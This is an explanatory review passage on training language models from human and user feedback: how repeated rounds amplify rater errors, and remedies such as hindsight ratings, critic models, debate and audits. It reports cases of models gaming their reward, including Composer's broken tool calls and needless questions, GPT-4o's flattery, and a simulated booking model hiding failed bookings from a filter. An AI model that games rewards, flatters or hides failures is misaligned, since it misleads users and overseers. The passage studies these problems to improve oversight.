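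Meta's comparison is the cleanest of the three, but the decline in helpfulness has two possible explanations. Training on hearts may have rewarded less helpful answers, or adding an objective may have reduced the influence of the other objectives on training. Han and colleagues favour the second and found that hearts and helpfulness were generally positively correlated. Training another version with the same weight on an unrelated objective would have helped to settle the question. Meta's predictor also learned from reactions to earlier models, so its labels were not fresh.

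Cursor's labels were fresh and came from real users, but both of its published exploits bypassed people's judgement. OpenAI's update is therefore the best commercial example of a model exploiting what people like, though it also has the least published detail about training.

### Later products

Meta's later work gave user reactions a smaller role. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 generations of models that play user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators supplied the main reward, because user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering. The team tried predictors for five kinds of user reaction, including hearts, but kept only the two that predicted a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. These two helped select training examples. Nie and colleagues call the effective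 use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

The choice of which user reaction to reward strongly affects what a model learns. Rewarding heart reactions had taught Meta's earlier model to say goodbye, while rewarding continued conversation would discourage goodbyes, even when a tired user needs one. The later project also asked annotators to mark responses that repeated a stock phrase, which should catch habits like the farewells. To keep the reward model from learning superficial preferences, the team filtered out comparisons based on differences in length or emoji count.

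Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8 per cent on a measure of breadth and 19.4 per cent on a measure of depth. But engagement was the declared goal, and annotators ranked responses by how engaging they were. As with viewing time on Kuaishou, we can't tell from these results whether talking to the characters longer made people better off.

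The same click can also mean different things in different products. MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* discusses role-play apps in which users can ask for a new version of a reply. They do this most at turning points in a story, such as a confession, to create their own "perfect moment". A formula that treated every such request as a rejection would penalize the model for the scenes users cared about most.

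Companies have meanwhile begun training models on records of real use at a much larger scale. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) reports that the model launched in July 2026. Cursor, which trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, says it learned from trillions of tokens of data on how developers work with AI agents. A model can learn from such records by imitation, without using users' reactions as a reward, so the amount of data alone does not show that Grok 4.5 is another case of training on live feedback.

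Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models change over time. Almost half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. But three weaknesses grew worse, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Live feedback may have contributed to this, but so may feedback from paid annotators, who can also favour agreement.

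## Whether repeated rounds amplify exploitation or expose it

Repeating the cycle of rating and training can turn a small rater error into a strong habit in the model, or it can make the habit so common that somebody notices and steps in.

### Small tilts add up

Suppose each round starts from the policy that the last round produced, and raters score every response as they did before. The first round gives p₁ ∝ p₀ × e^(t × H). The second tilts p₁ in the same way:

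p₂(y) ∝ p₁(y) × e^(t × H(y)) ∝ p₀(y) × e^(2t × H(y)).

After n rounds the exponent is n × t × H, so ten rounds at t = 1 produce the same policy as one round at t = 10. In the three-answer example, the share of correct answers falls from 72 per cent after the first round at t = 1 to 45 per cent after the tenth.

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) gives a more general derivation, in which the reward changes from stage to stage and the final policy depends on the sum of all the rewards. An error in only one stage therefore counts once, while an error common to every stage grows with the number of stages. The paper presents this accumulation as an advantage because it divides one difficult optimisation into easier steps, and it is an advantage as long as the rewards are right.

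A developer can easily overlook the accumulation, because the KL penalty in each round measures only the distance from the latest policy and leaves out any earlier movement. In the three-answer example, none of the ten rounds moves the policy by a KL divergence of more than about 0.08, and the tenth moves it by only 0.005, but the divergence between the first policy and the last is 0.81.

Restarting every round from the original policy prevents the accumulation. The developer keeps the new labels and reward model but discards the old tilt, so every round at t = 1 ends with 72 per cent correct answers. Restarting does not help if a single round is too strong, and it also stops good changes from accumulating. Wolf and colleagues found restarts the most reliable design when the problem was reward-model error, but they name this limit on progress as the main drawback of restarts.

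Training setups differ in what they carry over from one round to the next. According to Wolf and colleagues, Bai and colleagues restarted their policy at each update in 2022. Williams and colleagues carried the latest version forward in their simulations. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) note in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that some developers periodically replace the reference policy with a newer one, and that widely used open-source training software supports this.

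### Policies that never settle

Chen, He and colleagues also show that repeated rounds can go wrong in ways that the tilting formula with a fixed H does not capture. They analyse identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. Its solution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(t × W(y)),

where W(y) is the chance that raters prefer y to a response drawn at random from the sampling distribution. If developers sample from the current policy, the rivals change every round, and so does W.

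When the updates are large and most of the samples come from the current policy, the policy can collapse onto a few extreme responses if raters' preferences follow one consistent order. If their preferences form a cycle, the policy can instead move around that cycle indefinitely.

Repeated training rounds can cycle through the same behaviors even when each rater's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank brief answers first, detailed ones second, and cautious ones third. Another third rank them detailed, cautious, brief, and the rest rank them cautious, brief, detailed. Two-thirds of raters then prefer brief to detailed, two-thirds prefer detailed to cautious, and two-thirds prefer cautious to brief. A policy trained on their choices could shift from detailed answers to brief ones, then to cautious ones, and back to detailed ones. A developer might mistake each shift for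 a new exploit or the correction of an old one, although no rater's preferences had changed.

Chen, He and colleagues prove that the process settles down under other parameter choices, and they find similar behaviour for DPO.

### Continuing compared with restarting

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, compared continued and restarted training directly. They first gave small language models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone. In each later cycle, they ran DPO with the latest model's answer as the chosen response and the original model's as the rejected one. This imitates users who always prefer the newest version. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100.

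When each cycle continued from the last model, both traits generally grew stronger, and in some runs they reached an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, they mostly stayed level or faded. Restarted training amplified a trait only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even then the growth stopped after the second cycle. These results match the tilting formula. But the experiment built in a constant preference for the newest model, so it cannot show how often real raters have one.

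Roe and colleagues also trained models to imitate their predecessors' outputs, without preference labels. When the outputs were free-form documents, a trait grew markedly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. When they were chat answers, growth was fragile. In one case, a trait that grew with 24 initial examples weakened with 26. These results suggest that repeated training does little to amplify a trait without a preference favoring it. However, these runs usually restarted from the original model each cycle, which may also have limited the traits' growth.

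Strong amplification often damaged the text. One imitation run ended in answers made up almost entirely of lucky emojis, and some DPO runs produced short, repetitive sentences. Roe and colleagues call this loss of coherence a natural deterrent, since a developer would notice it. The deterrent was weaker in continued DPO, where amplification was most reliable. Coherence scores stayed quite high in most of the runs that amplified superstitious optimism. A model could likewise become more flattering while staying fluent.

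### When both answers have the same flaw

Comparisons have a blind spot that grows as a flaw spreads. Suppose two responses have true qualities R₁ and R₂, and raters overrate both by the same amount b because of a shared flaw. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater picks the first is

σ((R₁ + b) − (R₂ + b)) = σ(R₁ − R₂).

When both responses in a pair have the flaw, the rater's error cancels and the label contains no information about the flaw. The reward model can learn to favour or penalise the flaw only from mixed pairs, in which one response has it and the other lacks it. If a share s of the policy's responses have the flaw, and the developer samples both responses from that policy, 2s(1 − s) of the pairs are mixed. That is 18 per cent when a tenth of responses have the flaw, 50 per cent when half do, and 2 per cent when 99 in 100 do.

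Amplification can slow once a policy gives biased responses almost every time. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes five rounds of RLHF with an unwanted bias in the preference data. The share of biased responses rose about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, then more slowly in the fourth and much more slowly in the fifth. By then, the best policy from the previous round was biased in almost every response, so most new comparisons were between two biased responses. Response quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

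A reward model that fitted the Bradley–Terry formula exactly would not have produced this slowdown, because the remaining mixed pairs would have supported the same score gap however many uninformative pairs the researchers added. The actual reward model apparently gave the bias less weight as mixed pairs became rarer. A larger reward model or longer training might not have this effect, so the slowdown is an unreliable safeguard.

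The slowdown also doesn't remove the flaw. If each round continues training the same policy, nearly every answer may already have the flaw by the time the labels stop favouring it, and nothing then reduces it. If raters later learn to dislike the flaw, they can express this in only about 20 of the next 1,000 comparisons, because in nearly all the others both answers have it.

Pairing new responses with old ones keeps mixed pairs in the data. Roe and colleagues did this in their main DPO experiment, where every rejected response came from the original model, and it probably helped the traits keep growing. Mixed pairs strengthen a flaw as long as raters like it, but they also let training weaken it if raters change their minds.

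Such a change could work quickly. Suppose that after ten rounds at t = 1, the raters in the three-answer example learn to recognise convincingly wrong answers and score them 0 instead of 1.2. Those answers had scored 0.2 more than correct ones in every round, for a total of 2. They now score 1 less per round, so two rounds restore the original ratio of one convincingly wrong answer to six correct ones.

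Actual training may not reverse so neatly. Wolf and colleagues attribute the poor recovery of their carried-over policies to a loss of entropy, or variety, in the outputs caused by long optimisation.

### From copied sentences to trained labellers

An early OpenAI project shows that many rounds of labelling can fail to expose a problem. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Paid labellers chose the best of four summaries of each text. The researchers collected labels throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times during each run.

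The model learned to copy whole sentences from the text. After training on 60,000 labels, it did so 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time for news articles, although it also learned to skip greetings and other preambles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of the Reddit posts and 84 per cent of the articles. Copying the first three sentences of the text was an even cruder method, and labellers liked it slightly better.

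Some of this preference for copied text was reasonable, because copied sentences are usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 in each set before training. Their instructions had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Even so, the researchers thought accuracy could not explain why labellers so strongly preferred copied text to human-written summaries. They concluded that the labellers were judging something different from the quality the model was meant to learn, and suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm accuracy.

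Rates of agreement support that suspicion. On Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same summary 61 per cent of the time, but a researcher and a labeller did so only 38 per cent of the time. Labellers agreed with each other more often than with researchers, at 46 per cent, as we would expect if many of them shared a shortcut.

Continuous collection made the problem harder to detect. Scale AI, which supplied the labellers, tested them with check questions mixed in with the real ones. The check questions used the original model's outputs, so they looked less like the real questions as the policy changed. A labeller could pass the checks without judging the new outputs well. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a run ended.

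A more dramatic failure in the same project came from a software bug that reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. Anyone rating the outputs that night would have seen the problem but could only choose among bad answers. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving labellers an equivalent of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a factory worker stop the production line.

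Several of the same researchers changed the procedure in their next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They collected labels in large batches and retrained their models between batches, which gave them time to check the work. New labellers completed paid training that explained why the researchers had preferred one summary to another, and the researchers kept only those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. The researchers also answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements by video call. Before comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what they took each one to mean without seeing the original post, which brought out ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

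On the comparisons the researchers had checked most heavily, labellers now agreed with them 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. Each question had two options instead of four, so guessing would give 50 per cent agreement. Simply copying text from Reddit posts now did poorly, whereas the earlier labellers had preferred a post's first three sentences to its human-written summary 97 per cent of the time.

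The improvement cannot be attributed to the new procedure alone, because the models were also larger, the training algorithm was different and the researchers had selected the Reddit posts more carefully. Raters also still preferred longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the largest model's advantage over ordinary supervised training.

The new labellers still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. Stiennon and colleagues examined these cases and generally agreed with the labellers. The earlier labellers may therefore have been partly right about news. A developer has to judge some of the outputs independently to tell whether a surprising preference is a mistake.

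The researchers found the copying problem by reading outputs and comparing the labellers' choices with their own. They had not noticed it from the sixty thousand labels alone. Part of their remedy was to use less fresh feedback, accepting a reward model that was somewhat less accurate on the newest outputs to get better judgement from the labellers.

### Raters who become stricter

Raters may also change without any intervention. Stiennon and colleagues checked for what they call labeller drift by including the same kind of comparison in most batches, between a summary from their supervised model and one written by a human. How often labellers preferred one to the other stayed roughly constant. By contrast, in an early version of Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, ratings from 1 to 10 tended to drift as labellers got used to the changing policy.

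A much larger study has since found the same difference between absolute and relative judgements. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. Voters compare answers from two models, whose names are hidden until after the vote, and can choose either answer, declare a tie or click "both are bad".

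On average, 17.1 per cent of these votes were "both are bad". The share rose steadily, whichever way the researchers compared the votes.

| What the comparison holds fixed | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| The pair of models | 1.71 points |
| The pair of models, 2024 only | 1.91 points |
| The pair and the voter, with separate effects for each | 1.90 points |
| The exact combination of voter and pair | 2.30 points |
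| The pair, counting only each voter's first recorded vote | 1.25 points |

Newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023 had been, so practice on the site cannot fully explain the rise in harshness. The rise also remained after the researchers adjusted for prompt language, content and difficulty, and for changes to the website.

The relative ranking did not show this trend in 2024. When voters picked a winner that year, they chose the stronger model 66.5 per cent of the time, and that share had a monthly trend of 0.00 points (standard error 0.13). The share was less stable in 2023, falling by several points in the first months, but there were few votes in that period.

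Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest that people's standards rise as the best available models improve. The average model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score 78 per cent against the average model of May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4 per cent of all votes, including those on new models, at the start and 20.6 per cent at the end. The researchers can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of anything else that changed steadily over those months. The site also identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may sometimes have been several people.

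Training on comparisons could miss voters' growing strictness. Suppose two answers have a quality of 0.4 and 0.5, and a voter's minimum standard rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Both answers go from acceptable to unacceptable, but the second is still better by 0.1. A reward model trained on the voter's choices would learn the same gap as before. It would not learn that voters had become dissatisfied with every answer the policy gives.

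Labels for single responses, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down, would reflect raters becoming stricter, but a developer who pooled them across several years would mix lenient old labels with strict new ones. Newer kinds of answer might then look worse than older ones only because people had judged them later.

Developers can correct for drift in ratings by having people keep rating a few unchanged models. Of 18 unchanged models with enough votes, 17 had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu subtracted the drift they measured on pairs of other models, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

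The study shows that voters became stricter over time, but not that they got better at finding mistakes. It has no record of which answers were correct, and its measure of which model is stronger comes from the votes themselves. The data therefore can't show whether voters noticed more flaws or wanted more from the same answers. A voter bored with ordinary correct answers could still approve a convincing wrong one.

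There is less evidence about how individual raters change during training. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on Converse's 1964 survey research, in which people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly related on several issues. They expect similar instability when annotators judge unfamiliar or value-laden matters, and less when one response is clearly better. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from their data moved average harm ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This is evidence of unstable judgement, but they did not follow annotators through successive rounds of training. Still, a developer who sees raters reverse a verdict shouldn't assume that the raters have learned something.

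### When an exploit becomes a bug report

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor are more optimistic about repeated rounds. They argue that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, but the company learns what to fix from each attempt. When a model cheats in a simulated environment, it earns a higher score and there is no one outside the benchmark to object. Real programmers are harder to fool because they are trying to get work done.

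The argument depends on a condition that Jackson and colleagues state themselves, that raising the reward must produce a better model if the reward captures what users want. But a reward that captured this could not be exploited. Composer's broken tool calls and needless questions increased its reward because the reward did not capture what programmers wanted. In such cases a higher reward is not evidence of a better model, and the exploitation has to be detected some other way.

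Cursor discovered the needless questions through its monitoring, when the share of responses with edits fell. Programmers may well have been annoyed, but Jackson and colleagues do not attribute the discovery to their complaints. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they discovered the broken tool calls.

A second measurement helps expose exploitation only if its errors differ from those of the reward. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update didn't reveal the problem because the trial users liked flattery too. Cursor's edit rate was useful because the exploit lowered it while the reward rose. What users want can also differ from quality. If users want validation, a reward that perfectly measures what they want will still train a model to validate them.

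Detection also requires a reviewer who can recognise the exploit. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 outputs in each round and recognises one in 20 of the exploits they contain. If 2 per cent of outputs contain the exploit, the reviewer has about a 10 per cent chance of catching at least one in a given round. That chance rises to 39 per cent if 10 per cent of outputs contain it, and to 94 per cent if 55 per cent do. Amplification therefore makes detection more likely, and so does repetition. Even if the share stays at 2 per cent, the reviewer has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one over 30 rounds.

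If raters can never recognise an exploit, they won't catch it however often it appears or however many rounds are run. Anyone would notice a farewell given in reply to a greeting, but a false but plausible claim looks normal until somebody checks it. Raters could also become suspicious if they learned how often such claims were false, like the informed rater who distrusts clean logs, but they would need a source for that information.

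Finally, the developer needs to be able to correct the cause of the exploit. Cursor could fix its two exploits by changing its logging code and reward formula. But when raters themselves are mistaken, discovering the exploit does not change how they will judge the next output. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, filtering out one way of hiding failed bookings only led the model to another. Cursor's experience therefore supports the bug-report argument for faults in how feedback is measured, but provides little evidence about errors in human judgement.

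Frequent releases can also make a gradual decline harder for a developer's own tests to detect. Suppose each of 30 successive versions is 0.5 per cent worse than the last on some measure of quality. A test that compares each version only with its predecessor may never find a significant decline, although the total loss is about 14 per cent. Comparing the newest version with the first would be far more likely to reveal it.

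## Changing what raters see, when they judge and who checks them

Raters who approve the short leap-year program might judge it better if they saw it fail on the year 2100, read a critique that mentioned century years, or read another model's argument against it. The developer could also keep the rating process the same and have someone else check a sample of the outputs. All these measures can reduce rater error, but the policy then trains under the new arrangement and may learn to exploit the remaining errors.

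### Judging after the outcome

People usually rate advice before they know how it turned out. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) have raters judge it after seeing a simulated outcome.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and no television in the shop has it. A suitable television at the lowest price would be worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If a chatbot falsely says that one television qualifies and the customer is 90 per cent convinced, the customer expects

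0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

from the purchase, whereas an honest answer promises 0. An immediate rating therefore favours the false claim. Once the television arrives, the false claim has cost the customer 1 and the honest answer has cost nothing, so the ranking reverses.

The chatbot's words can change what the customer expects, but they cannot change the simulated outcome of a purchase as long as the developer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's input. Liang and colleagues conclude that the simulator can even be the model's own picture of the world, because the model gains nothing by distorting it. But the model can still get good ratings by exploiting mistakes the simulator already makes. If the simulator wrongly represents a television as 8K, recommending it will get good ratings no matter how many real buyers are disappointed.

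Liang and colleagues trained Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to give advice on shopping, restaurants and university courses. A larger Llama model played the customer and simulated the outcomes. In the shopping task, satisfaction rose and true utility fell below zero when the models were trained on immediate ratings, but both rose when they were trained on hindsight ratings.

They then tested two versions of the shopping adviser on 200 people, who rated it before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

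| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two advisers about equally before they knew the outcome, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. But the test covered only ten shopping scenarios, and simulated customers supplied all the training ratings. Outcomes were also unusually easy to establish, because details such as whether a television has 8K resolution can be checked in a table of features, which isn't possible for career advice.

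Participants who bought nothing received no further information. If training follows the same rule, it will never correct a chatbot that talks customers out of a good purchase. The booking model in Williams and colleagues' simulations avoided correction in a similar way when a filter blocked its false confirmations.

Waiting for real outcomes would avoid the simulator's mistakes, but the policy might have changed many times before the results came in. The developer would then have more accurate ratings of outputs that the model no longer produces.

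### Critiques and evidence

Confirming a mistake is usually easier than finding it. The 2022 paper *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* proposed model-written critiques as a defence against answers that exploit human biases. Labellers who received critiques reported more flaws, most of them taken directly from the critiques.

OpenAI applied the idea to its own training data. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 generation, to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, described each bug and then ranked several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew of at least one real bug, a critique could not persuade them just by sounding thorough.

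On code with naturally occurring mistakes, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more comprehensive reviews than those working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did. Critics that listed more problems found more real bugs but also invented more. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off but did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

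They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, they asked a person to review the answer again with the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases the person lowered the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second annotator gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6 per cent of the time. The gap overstates how much critiques help a rater, because the 24 per cent covers only answers in which the critic had flagged a problem.

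McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the assisted ratings. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better policies, but warned that critics could introduce new, consistent biases.

Suppose half of a policy's programs are correct and half contain a bug. Unaided raters miss each bug half the time, so a buggy program has a rater score of 0.5 and a correct one has a score of 1. Suppose all the raters then get the same critic, which always exposes nine-tenths of the bugs and never exposes the rest. The average error on buggy programs falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but programs with bugs that the critic misses now score 1.

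| Optimisation strength | Buggy programs, unaided raters | Buggy programs, raters with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| t = 1 | 38% | 30% |
| t = 10 | 0.7% | 9% |

The critic helps when optimisation is weak but does harm when it is strong. Unaided raters penalise every bug somewhat, and training can amplify that penalty. When raters use the critic, training doesn't push the policy to avoid bugs the critic misses. Using several different critics, or leaving some raters unaided, would make it less likely that all raters miss the same bugs.

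A shared critique can also make raters' judgements more alike. In a small study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers who received the same AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence of this effect, but a developer could easily mistake such agreement for reliability.

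Showing raters evidence without a verdict may reduce this problem. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker correctly judged 87.7 per cent of the 1,918 sentences, and individual raters 75.1 per cent. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, so Jain and colleagues tried nine ways of helping raters with such sentences.

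The only form that significantly improved raters' overall accuracy on these 280 sentences, from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent, showed them the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. Their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent where the AI's verdict was right, and did not fall where it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters more when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong.

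The benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided raters reached 82.7 per cent accuracy on the full set, and showing raters evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences. Showing the full reasoning with verdicts and confidence levels now made raters significantly less accurate. A developer who introduces assistance in the first round therefore needs to test it again in later rounds.

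Jain and colleagues also combined the two kinds of rater, using the AI's rating when it was confident and otherwise the majority vote of people who had seen the evidence. Accuracy was 91.3 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent when the people had no help. Practice may explain part of the difference, because the assisted ratings came after the unaided ones, and a later unaided round reached 90.3 per cent.

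A policy could also exploit this division of labour. The reported figures imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it handled alone. If its verdicts served as a reward, training would favour claims that the AI confidently misjudged, and no person would see them. Jain and colleagues measured the quality of the labels but did not train a model on them.

### Debate before a human judge

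In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges which is right. For the leap-year program, the opponent only has to name the year 1900, and the judge can run the program on it and see it fail. Debate should work best when a mistake can be exposed by a short reply like this that the judge can check.

Debate can also neutralise some biases. If a judge is impressed by confident prose and both sides use it, neither gains an advantage, just as a flaw shared by two responses doesn't affect a comparison between them. But a tactic that only one side can use still gives that side an advantage. For example, a false claim may take one sentence to make and a page to refute.

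*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. Judges answered questions about stories they had not read. With human debaters and advisers, judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. With AI debaters and advisers, the figures were 78 and 80 per cent, and the difference was not significant.

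The AI debaters quoted the stories less than half as much as people did, and about a third of what they quoted had already been quoted. The AI advisers were also much worse than people at defending a wrong answer, which made consultancy look safer than it would be with a persuasive model. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95 per cent confident were right only 88 per cent of the time.

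More recent studies of AI debaters are more encouraging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate helped people judge claims about COVID-19 using only the models' arguments, without access to the scientific sources. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report that debate helped human judges but not weaker AI judges. Simulations with AI judges may therefore be a poor guide to how debate affects people.

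The format in which raters see AI arguments also matters. Jain and colleagues tested a one-turn debate in which raters saw one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. This did not improve the raters' accuracy, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. Neither side could answer the other, so raters did not see an exchange that might have exposed a false claim.

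These human studies test whether debate improves a judgement, but not what happens when a policy trains on many such judgements. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains the models, but with an AI judge. One model, Alice, solves a problem, and another, Bob, criticises or supports the solution. The paper reports that debate training reduced reward hacking, but Bob's reward stopped rising early in training. Suggested explanations include that the judge was too noisy to provide a clear signal, or that it too rarely changed its first assessment. A human judge with either fault would also give a critic little to learn from. Since both debaters train to win, they may learn to exploit the judge's remaining biases as well as to find real mistakes.

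### Correcting for what the rater believed

A developer can also leave the ratings as they are and correct for the rater's beliefs during training, as Lang and colleagues did in their simulated software installations. A small error in estimating those beliefs matters more when raters have similar beliefs, because their ratings then provide almost the same information. In the earlier example, a successful installation is worth 1 and a hidden failure −0.5. Suppose one rater believes that 80 per cent of clean logs are successes, and another believes that 20 per cent are. If the developer wrongly puts the first rater's figure at 75 per cent, the inferred value of a hidden failure is −0.53, which is nearly right. If the second rater's true figure is 70 per cent instead of 20, the same mistake about the first rater gives −1.55.

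Nobody can specify a real person's beliefs exactly, so Lang and Forré ask when a more general model of beliefs is good enough. They conclude that it must be able to represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows, a property they call covering. It must also leave no ambiguity about the values, which rules out models that are too flexible.

They illustrate the problem with a hand that can press a button on a two-by-two grid. The rater sees the grid only from below and cannot tell the top row from the bottom one. A very flexible model could assign +1 to pressing beside the button in the top row and −1 to the same mistake in the bottom row. These values would cancel in every rating, so the ratings could not rule them out. The ambiguity disappears under the assumption that the rater doesn't care which way round the grid is.

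*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) takes a simpler approach, adjusting how much a choice influences training. In the usual formula, the chance of choosing one response over another is σ(*a* × (r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' rewards and a low value of *a* means that the rater's choices are close to random. Earlier methods set *a* for a type of feedback, a rater or a whole scenario. This one sets it for particular responses, so that training can give a biased choice less weight without discarding good judgements about the same prompt. But no positive value of *a* reverses a preference, so if most raters choose the wrong answer and no other data bears on it, the reward model will still favour that answer.

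Both corrections can become outdated as the policy changes. If the policy produces a new kind of log or argument, raters may form beliefs that the developer's model does not predict, and training would then reward the wrong thing. The evidence for belief modelling so far consists of theory and toy examples.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction for a single known bias, the preference for answers that agree with a user's false belief. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the belief and 0 if it does not. On prompts that contain a false belief, training replaces the reward r with

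r − λ × A, where λ = max(0, (1/t) × log(m₁/m₀)).

As before, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(t × r) among the starting policy's agreeing and other responses.

Suppose 20 per cent of responses agree with the user and the rest correct the user. Half of the agreeing responses score 2 and half score 0, while every correction scores 1. Both groups have the same mean score, but at t = 3 training would raise agreement to 72 per cent because the highest scores dominate the exponential average. The formula's penalty, about 0.77, brings agreement back to exactly 20 per cent.

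If training reaches its exact optimum, the penalty guarantees that the trained policy agrees with the false belief no more often than the starting policy did. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that meet this condition, the penalised one is closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced.

The penalty does not reduce agreement that was already present or change the ranking within the agreeing responses. In the example, nearly all the agreeing responses that remain are the kind that scored 2, so agreement is no more common but may be more flattering. Calculating λ separately for every prompt would be impractical at scale. Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value for all prompts with false beliefs, which prevents agreement from increasing on average but not on every prompt.

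A developer must know which beliefs are false and have a detector that recognises agreement with them. Agreement can be implicit, as when an answer mentions only facts that support the user's view. If the detector misses such answers, training will favour them. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an agreement penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling, but they have not tested whether their minimal version of the penalty preserves the other benefits of RLHF.

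Most importantly, someone has to identify the bias in advance. A penalty on agreement doesn't stop a model from inventing quotations or writing programs that fail in 2100.

### Audits by experts and by execution

An audit can find flaws nobody has named. The developer takes a small sample of the current policy's outputs and compares the raters' verdicts with better ones, obtained either from experts with enough time or by running the code. The average difference is an estimate of E_p[b], the amount by which raters overrate the policy. For the three-answer policy, it would rise from about 0.12 before training to 0.66 at t = 10, while the ratings kept improving.

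When a program can be run, running it is the easiest way to check it. The pattern of leap years repeats every 400 years, so testing a leap-year program on 400 consecutive years shows whether it is correct. The short program is wrong in only three of those years, so a rater who tried three years at random would have about a 2 per cent chance of noticing.

For outputs that a computer cannot check, the size of the sample and the skill of the experts both matter. If a flaw affects a share s of outputs and an expert recognises it with probability d, the chance that n random checks find at least one case is

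1 − (1 − s × d)ⁿ.

If 2 per cent of outputs contain a flaw and experts always recognise it, experts who check 150 outputs have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case. If they recognise the flaw only half the time, the chance falls to about 78 per cent, and they need to check about 300 outputs to bring it back to 95 per cent.

The developer can estimate d by planting known flaws in the sample, as OpenAI's contractors did when they inserted bugs to train CriticGPT. The estimate may be inaccurate, since McAleese and colleagues found inserted bugs harder to catch than natural bugs raters had already noticed.

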